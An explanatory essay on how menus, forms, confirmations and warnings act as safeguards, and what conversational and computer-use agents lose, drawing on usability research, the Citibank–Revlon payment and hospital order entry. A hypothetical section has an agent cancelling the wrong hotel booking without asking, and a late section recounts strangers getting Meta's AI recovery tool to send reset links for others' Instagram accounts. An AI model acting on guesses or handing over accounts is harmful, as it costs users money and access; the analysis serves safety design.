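# Safeguards that graphical interfaces provided, and what happens to them in conversational agents

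## What safeguards did menus, forms and confirmation screens provide?

A graphical interface lets a person operate software directly through menus, buttons and forms, for example to book a hotel, pay a bill or delete a file. The screen limits what people can do at any moment and shows them what the system currently holds. Before a serious step, a confirmation screen often shows people an action they started themselves and asks them to confirm it. These features work as safeguards because they block some accidents and leave evidence of what a person agreed to. Designers added most of them to make software easier to use, and few thought of the result as a safety system.

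A conversational agent is an AI system that takes requests in ordinary language and can act on them as well as answer. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text. To cancel a booking, for example, the model has to write a tool call, a structured request that names an action and fills in the details. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result. Before carrying out a call, the harness can show the user an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the action the agent chose.

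Some agents, called computer-use agents, work through the same screens that people use. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (van Dam, 2025) describes the loop they run in. The harness takes a picture of the screen and sends it to the model with the user's request. The model drafts a plan and gives the first action as coordinates for a click, sometimes with text to type. The harness carries out the action and sends the model a picture of the changed screen, and the loop repeats until the plan is finished. ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can operate desktop software for its users (The Next Web, 2026).

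Ordinary people began letting agents manage their calendars, files and browsers at the start of 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). In July, more than a million people were using Codex, an OpenAI agent, for work outside software development, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots, the company's always-on personal agents, were now open to Plus subscribers worldwide. The expansion was a step in what Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presents as a contest with Meta's agent Muse.

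### Direct manipulation and the two gulfs

*Direct Manipulation* (1983), by the University of Maryland computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, describes what programs that users loved had in common. In a direct manipulation system, the object of interest stays on the screen, and the person acts on it by pointing, dragging or pressing labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect shows at once. Shneiderman's favourite example was driving, in which a driver turns the wheel, watches the road swing round and corrects the turn. Office software of the period worked more like a car whose driver had to type LEFT 30 DEGREES and then type another command to find out where the car was.

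Typed commands also made accidents easy. Shneiderman used half a dozen text editors in a week, and the letter K stood for "keep" in one and "kill" in another, where it deleted the file. A button labeled "Delete" removes that ambiguity, and an undo command lets users reverse the errors they still make. The 1983 article had less evidence behind it than its influence might suggest. Shneiderman drew mainly on conversations with enthusiasts, plus an earlier finding that people needed only half as long with full-screen editors as with editors that showed one line at a time. That finding covered only speed, and Shneiderman called for careful measurement of the other benefits.

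Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) offered a psychological explanation two years later in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*. They described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between what the person wants and the actions the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system displays and what the person needs to know to judge whether the goal has been met. In one of their examples, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising. If the gauge shows only the current level, the operator has to watch it, remember earlier readings and subtract. A gauge that shows the rate closes most of the gulf of evaluation.

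Hutchins and his colleagues also distinguished two metaphors for an interface. In the conversation metaphor, the interface stands between the person and a world that they and the system describe to each other but neither displays. In the model-world metaphor, the screen is the world, and the person acts directly on the objects in it, for example by moving a file. This makes some errors impossible because, as they put it, "you can't point at a nonexistent object". But language handles repeated operations, whole classes of objects and abstract descriptions far better than pointing does, and they expected direct manipulation to be good for some purposes and poor for others.

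Conversational agents bring back the conversation metaphor with a much more capable system. They narrow the gulf of execution because people can state their goals in their own words. But they can widen the gulf of evaluation, because people must either rely on the agent's account of what happened or check for themselves.

### Slips, mistakes and forcing functions

How much a screen can do about an error depends on what caused it. The notes for MIT's course *User Interface Design & Implementation* define a slip as a failure of execution, such as substituting one action for another in a familiar procedure. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting which step comes next. A mistake is an error in planning or in applying a rule, where the person does what they intended but the intention was wrong.

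Confirmation screens mostly protect against slips, in which people do something they didn't intend. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false missile alert through software that had a confirmation step. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) explains that, from the employee's own perspective, sending the alert was a mistake and not a slip, and that a request to confirm does little to stop someone who intends the action. The US Federal Communications Commission still found fault with the software. Drills and real alerts had the same screens, confirmation sequence and wording, which made slips more likely. A single employee could also both issue and confirm an alert, so the software didn't require a second person, who might have questioned the plan.

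A design that makes the wrong step impossible is a stronger safeguard than a request to confirm. Donald Norman, one of the three authors of the 1985 paper, calls anything in a design that narrows the possible actions a constraint. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, he reserves the term forcing function for the extreme case, where failure at one stage prevents the next step, as when a car will not start without its key. Safety engineers distinguish several types. An interlock forces operations into the proper order, so an automatic car stays in Park until the driver presses the brake. A lockout keeps people away from a danger, like the gate on a public staircase that stops a crowd fleeing a fire from running past the ground floor into the basement. A lock-in prevents someone from stopping too early.

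Software has its own versions of interlocks, lockouts and lock-ins. A "Continue" button that stays inactive until the form is complete is an interlock, and a greyed-out menu item is a lockout. Norman's example of a lock-in is the message that appears when someone closes a program without saving. He found it so dependable that he stopped saving before he quit and relied on the message instead.

People also defeat forcing functions that get in their way. Some train drivers tied down the "dead man's switch" that was supposed to stop the train if they lost consciousness. Norman advises keeping the nuisance small. He admires the staircase gate because it makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but is too slight a bother for anyone to prop open. On-screen warnings have a related weakness called habituation, where people stop paying attention to a prompt because they see it so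 often.

### What each safeguard guarantees

Suppose a traveller has booked two hotels in Lisbon through one travel site. Her booking at the Harbour Hotel is for 12 to 14 May, and she can cancel it for free. Her booking at the Station Hotel is for 14 to 17 May, and cancelling it costs €180. A friend then offers her a bed for the first two nights, so she wants to cancel the Harbour Hotel.

She opens the page called "My bookings", and both stays appear with their names, dates and prices. This is legible state, meaning that she can see and understand what the system holds before she acts. The guarantee is modest, because she can still choose not to read what is shown.

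When a user opens her Harbour Hotel booking, the page has buttons to change the dates, write to the hotel or cancel. These buttons are a bounded action set, the finite list of actions that an interface makes available at a given moment. A stay from last year has no cancel button. Any button she presses is therefore something the site can do to a booking that exists, though she may have opened the wrong booking. Van Dam compares menus to closed questions. A diner who is asked "chicken, fish or vegetables?" will choose something the kitchen can serve, but one who is asked "what would you like?" may not. Bounded action sets are also less flexible. Most banking apps have no way to send €40 each to two friends at once, because single transfers account for more than 95 per cent of daily use and an extra option would clutter the screen for everyone else.

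After a customer presses "Cancel booking", she must choose between a refund to her card and credit for a later trip on a short form. The "Continue" button does not work until she has chosen. A required field guarantees that there is an answer and, if the field starts blank, that the answer came from her. A pre-selected option weakens the second guarantee, and designers can use one to steer people, which is one of the practices that critics call dark patterns.

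The confirmation screen comes next. It shows the hotel's name, the dates, a charge of €0 and the refund due. If she had clicked the wrong row earlier, it would show "Station Hotel" and a charge of €180 while she could still fix the error without paying anything. Because the screen shows the terms and amounts before she commits, it helps with slips and also with one kind of mistake. If she had deliberately picked the Station, believing it was the free one, the €180 charge would show her that it wasn't.

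When a customer cancels a booking on a website, the booking stays in place until she presses "Yes, cancel" on the confirmation screen, so she has to agree to the cancellation herself. The site can also record the time, the account and the wording on the page, which both sides can check if she later disputes the cancellation.

The last safeguard, which hardly anybody designed, is that the whole procedure runs at human pace. No page advances until she acts, and if she closes the browser before the final press, both bookings stay as they were. After that press, reversal depends on the company. A site might let her restore the booking for an hour or so, but it cannot give back a room that the hotel has since sold to someone else. Shneiderman's undo command worked well for text because the editor had complete control of the document, whereas a travel site does not control the hotel.

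### What the screen enforces and what the server enforces

The traveller's bookings are stored in a database on the company's computers. Each time she presses a button on her screen, a request goes to a program on those computers, called the server. A server-side check is a rule that the server enforces regardless of what the interface shows or allows.

The page and the server often enforce the same rules. Greying out a button doesn't stop someone who can write a few lines of code from sending the server the request that the button would have sent, so careful developers make the server check the rule too. For a cancellation, the server can verify that the request comes from a logged-in account, that the booking belongs to that account, that the stay has not begun and that the refund field holds one of its two permitted values. It also applies the €180 charge to the Station Hotel even if a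 fault in the page left the charge off the screen.

Those rules still apply without the screen, but other safeguards have no equivalent on the server. The server receives a valid request about a real booking, but it cannot establish that the traveller read the terms, meant the Harbour and not the Station, or made the click herself. Pace falls between these cases, because a company can build a waiting period into the server, but few had a reason to when people already needed time to read and click through a form.

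### The same cancellation by a sentence

Now the traveller writes to an agent instead: "Cancel my Lisbon hotel, I'm staying with a friend." She knows which hotel she means, but her message could refer to either one.

She writes it in an empty text box. *Software as Content* (Xie and Xie, 2026) points out that such a box gives no sign of what the agent can do next or which details could be adjusted. The model makes a tool call to look up her bookings and finds two. A good agent will ask which one she means, but nothing forces it to, whereas the list of bookings forced her to click on one row. Suppose the model picks the Station Hotel and makes a second tool call, with that booking's number and "refund to card" in the required field. The server finds a valid account, a real booking, a future date and a complete request, so it cancels the stay and keeps €180. Every server-side check has worked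 as its developers intended, but the traveller wanted to cancel the other booking.

| Step | By form | By a sentence to an agent that uses tool calls | Server-side check in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the bookings | Present: she sees both, with dates and prices | Absent, unless the agent lists them for her | The account may see only its own bookings |
| Choose a booking and an action | Present: she picks from real bookings and available actions | Partly present: the options are still finite, but the model picks | The booking exists and is still open to cancellation |
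| Fill in the refund choice | Present: she picks card or credit | Partly present: the field has a value, which the model supplied | The value is one of the two permitted |
| See the terms and the charge | Present, before the last button | Absent, unless a message or approval prompt shows them | The correct charge applies, whether or not she saw it |
| Agree | Present: she presses the button | Depends on whether the harness asks her | None: a valid request counts as agreement |
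| Pause or withdraw | Present: each page waits for her | Weak: one call can follow another without waiting for her | None, unless the company built in a delay |
| Reverse the cancellation | If the site offers it | The same offer, if she notices in time | The company's own rule on restoring bookings |

The error arose when the model turned the traveller's sentence into a booking number without showing her anything. It does not fit neatly under slip or mistake, because her plan was sound and she typed what she meant to type.

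A computer-use agent would go through the site's own pages, so the list, the form and the confirmation screen would all still appear, but to the agent instead of the user. Designers wrote the line about the €180 charge for a person who would mind paying it. It now protects her only if the model weighs the charge as she would, or stops and tells her. An agent may also misread wording that people resolve from context. Van Dam gives the example of a "Cancel" button in the middle of a checkout, which might abort the whole purchase or only close a pop-up window. On a page for cancelling a hotel booking, the same label is even worse, because it could either cancel the booking or leave it in place.

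Makers of agents have restored some of the missing safeguards. At the launch of OpenAI's Dots, Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that these agents ask for approval before sensitive actions. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices a price drop on a television and starts a refund request once the user approves. How much protection this restores depends on what the prompt contains. A prompt with the words "Station Hotel, 14 to 17 May, charge €180" provides most of the protection of the old confirmation screen, while one that reads "Allow changes to your bookings?" gives the traveller very little to base the decision on.

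### The 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes

Researchers argued about this exchange of control for convenience long before language models existed. The Xerox Star was an early office computer with a graphical interface. In *Direct manipulation*, a retrospective on the Star, Johnson and Roberts observed that graphical interfaces encourage people to think of software as a tool, while natural-language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. They were curious to see which one users would prefer.

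In 1997 Shneiderman twice debated the question with Pattie Maes, who ran the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory. They met in January at a conference on intelligent user interfaces and in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta. ACM (1997) announced the Atlanta session and summarized Shneiderman's argument that agents work autonomously, but most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from both debates.

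Shneiderman's central argument was that people will take responsibility for what a computer does on their behalf only if they understand the display, can predict what their actions will do and feel in control. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that plotted their ages against the days each had waited for a decision on treatment. An odd line of points turned out to be a group from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He argued that a person can spot that line in a tenth of a second, but no one could have programmed an agent in advance to look for it. He added that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, even helpful ones. He also objected to describing agents as intelligent and autonomous because it makes the computer sound responsible for failures that a programmer or an operator caused.

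Maes replied that the world for which people had invented direct manipulation was disappearing. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its one user had put it. The web changed constantly and had no order that anyone could draw. Its new users could not program a video recorder, and they had more and more to keep track of, so at some point they would have to delegate. Better screens would not remove that need, she argued, just as a perfect interface for fixing her car's engine would not make her fix it. She accepted that delegating means giving up control over details, but said that people must understand what the agent does and where its limits lie, and must never feel out of control.

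For example, one of her systems, Kasbah, was a marketplace in which agents bought and sold second-hand goods for their owners. The owner of a U2 album could set an asking price of $12, a lowest price of $9 and a deadline of two months, and tell the agent to hold firm on price until near the deadline. The agent then negotiated alone. Later writers would call these settings scope, the limits of what a person authorised an agent to do in a given task. Kasbah's owners stated them as exact figures, whereas a conversational request such as "Cancel my Lisbon hotel" contains no figures.

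Shneiderman and Maes moved closer as they talked. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive methods could be useful "below the table", as long as the part people see stayed predictable. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation rather than replace it, that people must be able to bypass the agent, and that an agent needs a good application interface because it uses the application much as a person would. Today's computer-use agents fit that last description rather well. Shneiderman cited the failure of several commercial natural-language products as a sign that the approach did not work, but companies now sell natural-language agents to ordinary consumers. His point about responsibility, however, does not depend on how well the software understands English. Neither of them had an experiment that compared an agent with a screen on the same task, and Shneiderman ended by pleading for such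 studies.

An audience member asked how their positions applied to medicine and aviation, where errors are dangerous. Maes answered that she had kept to problems where errors do little harm, such as recommending the wrong web page, because she believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. People who used Kasbah's agents risked a few dollars on a second-hand CD. Consumer agents now handle refunds and bookings, where a single misreading can leave a traveller without a room and €180 out of pocket.

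## How well did these safeguards work on screens?

In 2013, users dismissed 7 per cent of warnings about malicious software in Firefox and 70 per cent of warnings about insecure connections in Chrome. Results for other on-screen safeguards vary about as widely. A fair comparison judges agents against screens as people actually used them, including the dialogs they dismissed without reading.

Most of the measurements come from warnings and consent dialogs, which appear often enough to be counted. Like confirmation screens, they interrupt a task to get a decision, but they concern actions the person didn't start. Research on approval prompts for agents starts from the same evidence. For example, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites the studies of Android permissions, licence-style dialogs and browser warnings described below.

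### Permission screens and consent dialogs

In 2011, anyone installing an app from Google's Android Market first saw a page listing what the app could use, such as the camera, contacts or text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether people read this page. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also met 25 people in a coffee shop and watched them install apps on their own phones, without telling them the study was about security.

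In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop test, 4 of 24 people (about 17 per cent) looked at them. Ten others knew the list existed but skipped it, and the remaining ten did not know about it. The group was small, but what the researchers observed closely matched what people reported in the survey, which makes the figure more believable.

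Few people understood the permissions either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. The marking was strict, though, and about half of all answers included at least one correct choice. Some of the confusion came from the layout, which put the permission to place phone calls under a large heading, "Services that cost you money". Thirty-two per cent of respondents thought this permission let an app charge their credit card, nearly as many as the 35 per cent who knew it let the app make calls.

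Three of the ten people who knew about the permission list but skipped it said that they used to read it. They had become habituated to it. About 90 per cent of apps triggered a permission warning, so people saw one almost every time they installed anything, and usually nothing bad followed. One participant had worried about apps that asked for her location, then stopped worrying because so many of them asked. Her conclusion was reasonable given her experience, but the warning looks the same when an app is malicious.

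People may also carry the habit from one dialog to another, and so ignore a dialog the first time they see it. In *Trained to accept*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested twelve variations of one consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording, and buttons that made clear the choice was voluntary, lowered the rate of consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to tell considered answers from automatic ones. They concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had presumably trained people to accept anything similar. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment varied the dialog but not users' past experience.

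A press of a button is therefore weak evidence of agreement, and a highlighted default makes it weaker. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed 150 university students a dialog about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors. Students who saw a highlighted "select all" button agreed to more uses of their data than students who did not see one. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often when reminded. Utz and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested consent notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. When the notice had nothing selected in advance, fewer than 0.1 per cent of visitors allowed every purpose. A site that pre-ticks its boxes will therefore record consent from many people who would not have ticked them.

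### Browser warnings

By 2013 many security specialists had concluded that warnings were useless. In a 2009 laboratory study of two older browsers, 90 per cent of participants clicked through a security warning to reach their bank's website. But when other researchers repeated the experiment, more than 40 per cent of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

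Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, measured how people responded to browser warnings outside the laboratory. They used anonymised statistics from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share them, and counted 25.4 million warnings over about two months. The warnings covered malware (malicious software), phishing (fake sites that steal passwords) and SSL errors, which occur when a browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right website. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to carry on.

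| Warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In five of the six cases, most people turned back. This is the best evidence that asking people to decide can work on a screen, and it comes from real browsing rather than from volunteers doing simulated shopping tasks.

The gap between the two SSL figures suggests that design matters, but less than the size of the gap implies. Chrome refused to open some important sites, such as PayPal, when their certificates failed. People would probably have heeded those warnings anyway, so leaving them out of the count could account for up to 15 of the 37 points. Firefox also remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who heeded the warning on one faulty site, but trusted another and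 visited it nine times, would have a click-through rate of 50 per cent in Firefox and 90 per cent in Chrome.

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports later experiments in which the warning's appearance explained between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers. The researchers then wrote a new warning for Chrome, replacing the title "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" with "Your connection is not private", followed by a single plain sentence. A bright blue button led back to safety, and the option to proceed was behind a grey text link. Once Chrome adopted the design, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

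The researchers also wanted people to understand the warning, but in 7,537 responses to short surveys, comprehension stayed low for every version they tested, including their own. People obeyed because the page made one choice look right. That works well in a browser, whose designers know that turning back is nearly always safe. It is less reassuring for the traveller's hotel booking, because neither "Yes, cancel" nor "Keep booking" is the safe answer for everyone, so she has to read the name of the hotel.

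Akhawe and Felt also found signs of habituation. The most common SSL error in Chrome made up 56 per cent of SSL warnings, and users clicked through it 82 per cent of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18 per cent, and users clicked through those warnings 57 per cent of the time, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. The most common error may also have been a false alarm more often, but the data could not show this. Either way, Akhawe and Felt recommended showing fewer warnings, because people learn from false alarms to ignore later warnings.

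Adding another confirmation step helped surprisingly little. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed theirs more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks, and 84 per cent of users who made the first two also made the third. People probably decide once and then just look for the button to continue. The 2015 work reported slightly better results for extra steps, with a gain of 2 to 15 per cent depending on how hard each step was.

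### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Browser users make these decisions alone and in seconds, but formal review by several people can also fail. In August 2020, three people at Citibank reviewed a payment under a formal procedure, and the bank still sent out $894 million by accident. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes the error in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), its opinion on who should keep the money.

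Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August, Revlon wanted to pay interest while a few lenders exchanged their share of the loan for a new one. The bank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as though Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff then had to divert the principal (the borrowed sum) to an internal "wash account" to keep it in the bank.

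Flexcube wired every payment out by default. To override this, the bank's manual required staff to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number beside each. The employee who entered the transaction ticked only PRINCIPAL. The error was easy to make because the screen seemed to confirm that the entry was right. According to the law firm Lowenstein's *Citibank's $900 Million Black Swan*, the entry clearly directed the principal to an internal account and included an instruction to overwrite the default.

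Citibank's "six-eye" rule required one person to enter the payment, a second to check it and a senior manager to give final approval. All three believed that the PRINCIPAL box was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The checker emailed the manager that the principal was set to go there, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

As the checker released the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. The warning gave no amount and did not distinguish interest from principal. Since $7.8 million in interest was supposed to leave, the checker clicked "YES". The $894 million in principal also left, from Citibank's own funds and three years before the loan was due. Screenshots that staff filed that evening showed both sums as paid, but the employee who sent them assumed that the larger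 one had gone to the wash account.

A routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits exposed the error at about nine the next morning. Even then, the team thought the software had broken. The manager warned colleagues in an email headed "Urgent Wash Account Does not Work".

Citibank asked for the money back and recovered about $385 million. Ten investment managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused to return it. Investors were then trading shares of the loan at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the lenders were very lucky to be repaid in full. After a trial in December 2020, a federal district court in New York let the managers' clients keep the money. The court relied on a rule called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of money it is owed if it had no notice of the mistake. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated that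 judgment. It held that the managers had notice of the mistake and that the rule did not cover a debt that was not yet due. Citibank settled with all ten that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2022).

The false missile alert in Hawaii had drawn criticism because one employee could both issue and confirm it. At Citibank, two more people reviewed the payment, but they missed the error because they relied on the same mistaken rule as the first employee. A warning that about $900 million was about to leave would have shown them that the rule was wrong. Better still, the software could have refused to wire out more than Revlon had sent in. Citibank compared the two amounts about fifteen hours after the money had gone.

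### Order-entry systems in hospitals

Hospitals began replacing handwritten prescriptions with computerised order entry partly to prevent errors. A doctor picks the patient, drug and dose from lists, so nobody has to decipher handwriting. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied one such system at a large teaching hospital. They surveyed 261 junior doctors and also used interviews, focus groups and observation. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

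Several errors came from the lists themselves. The screen listed doses in the sizes the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors mistook these for recommended doses. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy kept 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10, and a doctor might order too little. Patients' names appeared close together in small type, so it was easy to open the wrong record. A doctor might need to go through up to 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking. Every option on these lists was valid, but a doctor could still choose one that was wrong for the patient.

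The study shows that limiting users to a fixed set of actions replaces some errors with others. Illegible drug names disappear, for example, but doctors start to click on the wrong row. The study covered one hospital and one ageing system, and it collected reports of risk without counting injuries or comparing the system with paper, so it does not show that order entry did more harm than good.

A later review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of the alerts that these systems display about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. Some overrides were correct, because many alerts did not apply to the patient. But clinicians who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss them without reading.

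*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of a firmer safeguard with 1,981 clinicians in one hospital system. For half of them, the software almost completely blocked orders that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerously strong. These clinicians dropped the order after 57 per cent of alerts, against about 14 per cent in the comparison group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs.

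### Constraints and confirmations

The warfarin trial shows both sides of the distinction between constraints and confirmations, which applies to all these cases. A constraint makes an action impossible, so it works even when nobody is paying attention, whereas a confirmation relies on someone to notice that the action is wrong. Confirmations fail when people are habituated to them, as Android users were, and also when people are careful but misinformed, as at Citibank.

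The same product often has both notices that users can ignore and limits that it enforces regardless. Hardly anyone read Android's permission page, but the phone still stopped apps without permission to send text messages from sending any. Chrome let people click past most SSL warnings, but 20 per cent of those it displayed could not be bypassed, so they worked even for users who did not understand certificates. In Firefox the figure was 1 per cent.

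Designers can't turn every confirmation into a constraint, because a constraint needs a rule that is almost never wrong. Browsers let people override malware warnings because the list of dangerous sites occasionally includes a harmless one. Many actions have no such rule. For example, no rule could determine which of two bookings a traveller means to cancel, so the travel site has to ask her, and the reliability of her answer depends on how much attention she pays.

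Constraints also harm people whose needs the designer did not foresee. A form that requires a surname shuts out anyone with a single name, as many Indonesians have. Android's permissions page did not let users grant an app internet access but refuse it their contacts, so a user who objected to one item had to give up the app. The harm is mild in the banking apps that cannot split a payment between two friends, but it is worse when a constraint blocks access to something a person cannot do without, such as benefits or, in the warfarin trial, a drug.

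People who don't fit a form seldom give up. They type a full stop into the surname box, or pick the nearest option and explain the rest in a comment that nobody may read. The record then contains a false entry that passed every check. Citibank's staff did much the same on a larger scale when they wanted to pay interest and rearrange a loan. The software offered no such transaction, so they entered it as Revlon repaying the whole loan. The accident began with a need that the menu didn't cover but that a request in ordinary language could express.

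## What is lost when a fixed menu becomes an open request?

If Citibank's staff could have typed "pay the interest and keep the principal here", they would not have had to disguise the transaction as a repayment. But when users can type any request, designers no longer have what a fixed menu gives them, a list of everything that can happen next that they can check before anyone uses the software.

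### Checking a finite list

*Programming interfaces and basic topology* (2009) describes such a list with simple mathematics, using a cash machine as an example. To its user, the machine is always in some state s, such as a certain bank balance. Each state has a set A(s) of commands that the user may give. The machine responds to each command, and the response determines the next state. Anyone who knows the starting state and every command and response since then can therefore work out the current state.

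On the traveller's page for the Harbour Hotel, A(s) has three members: change the dates, write to the hotel and cancel. The page for last year's stay has no cancel button, so the set is smaller. *Teaching Concurrent Software Design* (2017) gives a simpler example, an app that counts up and down between two limits. The app has one state for the minimum, one for the maximum and one for everything between, and the buttons that work in each state match the steps that state allows.

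Suppose a site offers five actions at every step and a task takes four steps. There are at most 5⁴ = 625 paths through it, and a test program can try them all. With 50 actions at each step, there are up to 6.25 million paths, but designers can sometimes check individual transitions (moves from one state to the next) instead of whole paths. Twenty pages with five buttons each have only 100 transitions, however many steps a person takes. If the only one that cancels a booking is the button on the confirmation screen, no one can cancel a booking on the site without going through that screen.

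Engineers do this kind of checking for equipment where a wrong step is dangerous. *Evaluation of Formal IDEs for Human-Machine Interface Design and Analysis* (2017) describes a method for a cockpit panel with barometer settings. Engineers model the panel and the operator's task separately, then use software to compare the two models. This can reveal sequences that the panel allows but the task rules out, and steps that the operator needs but the panel lacks.

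Ordinary software rarely gets this treatment. A travel site has few kinds of page, but its state also depends on accounts, prices, dates and other people's bookings. *Automated Inference of Past Action Instances in Digital Investigations* (2014), which concerns reconstructing events on a suspect's computer, warns that even the simplest real system has too many states to compute in practice. A short list of states is useful only if someone goes through it. The three boxes on Citibank's payment screen had only 2³ = 8 combinations of ticks, and someone could have worked out in an afternoon where the money would go for each.

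### From buttons to tools

A typed tool has named fields, each of which accepts only a stated kind of value. The traveller's agent might have a typed tool for cancelling, with one field for the booking and another for the refund. With two bookings and two kinds of refund, only four calls are possible however she phrases her request, and the site's developers can test them all. But she could phrase it in thousands of ways, and the developers cannot list which phrasings would lead the agent to cancel the Harbour Hotel and which the Station.

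Other tools are much more general, and developers can check less about them in advance.

| What one call can do | Number of possible calls | What developers can check in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one of two bookings, with a refund to card or as credit | 4 | Every call and its result |
| Send a message of 100 letters and spaces to one of ten contacts | About 10¹⁴⁴ | Who can receive a message, but not its content |
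| Click a point on a screen of 1920 × 1080 dots | 2,073,600 | Where a click can land, but not what it will do |
| Run any command on a computer | No useful limit | What the account or machine can reach, but not each command |

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the same click could log someone in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is under it. A rule based only on click coordinates would therefore provide almost no protection.

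The number of tools matters less than how general they are. An agent may have only five tools, four of them narrow, but if the fifth runs commands, it can do the work of the other four and much more. Developers can still limit that tool from outside, for example by running it on a machine that has no access to the user's bookings.

### The takeover of Instagram accounts

People who lose access to an Instagram account have to convince Meta, which runs Instagram, that the account is theirs. According to Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), in December 2025 its systems looked for the person's usual device and familiar locations, and people could also choose to record a selfie video to prove who they were. Meta did not publish a full list of its checks.

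In March 2026 Meta released an AI support assistant worldwide. Meta (2026) announced that the assistant could reset passwords, change profile settings and report scams for users, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada.

Between 17 April and 31 May, strangers used an AI-assisted recovery tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains how. Locked-out users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system failed to check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to addresses unconnected to it. Whoever received a link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication,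 which requires a code as well as a password.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected. The first report of that filing, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gave the figure as "at least" 20,225. But Meta's letter to Nebraska describes its count for that state as an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the rightful owners. According to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*, Meta also regards the total as an upper bound.

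Meta turned the tool off and cancelled the outstanding links on the day it discovered the problem. It also required the owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. A spokesman soon said the company had fixed the issue, but more users reported losing their accounts the next day, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. On 12 June, Meta told users in its *Notice of security incident* (2026) that "a bug in our account recovery system" was responsible and that it had fixed the bug.

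### Whether the chat was to blame

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* first reported the incident and presented it as proof of the extreme risk of handing technical support to AI. Meta said "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in ordinary code in a separate part of the system.

Two hypothetical changes support Meta's explanation. If a web form with boxes for a username and an email address replaced the assistant, the server would still send the link to whatever address a stranger typed. Adding the missing comparison would make the server refuse the stranger even with the assistant in place, however persuasive the request. The fault therefore lay in the server, which lacked a check that it needed under either interface.

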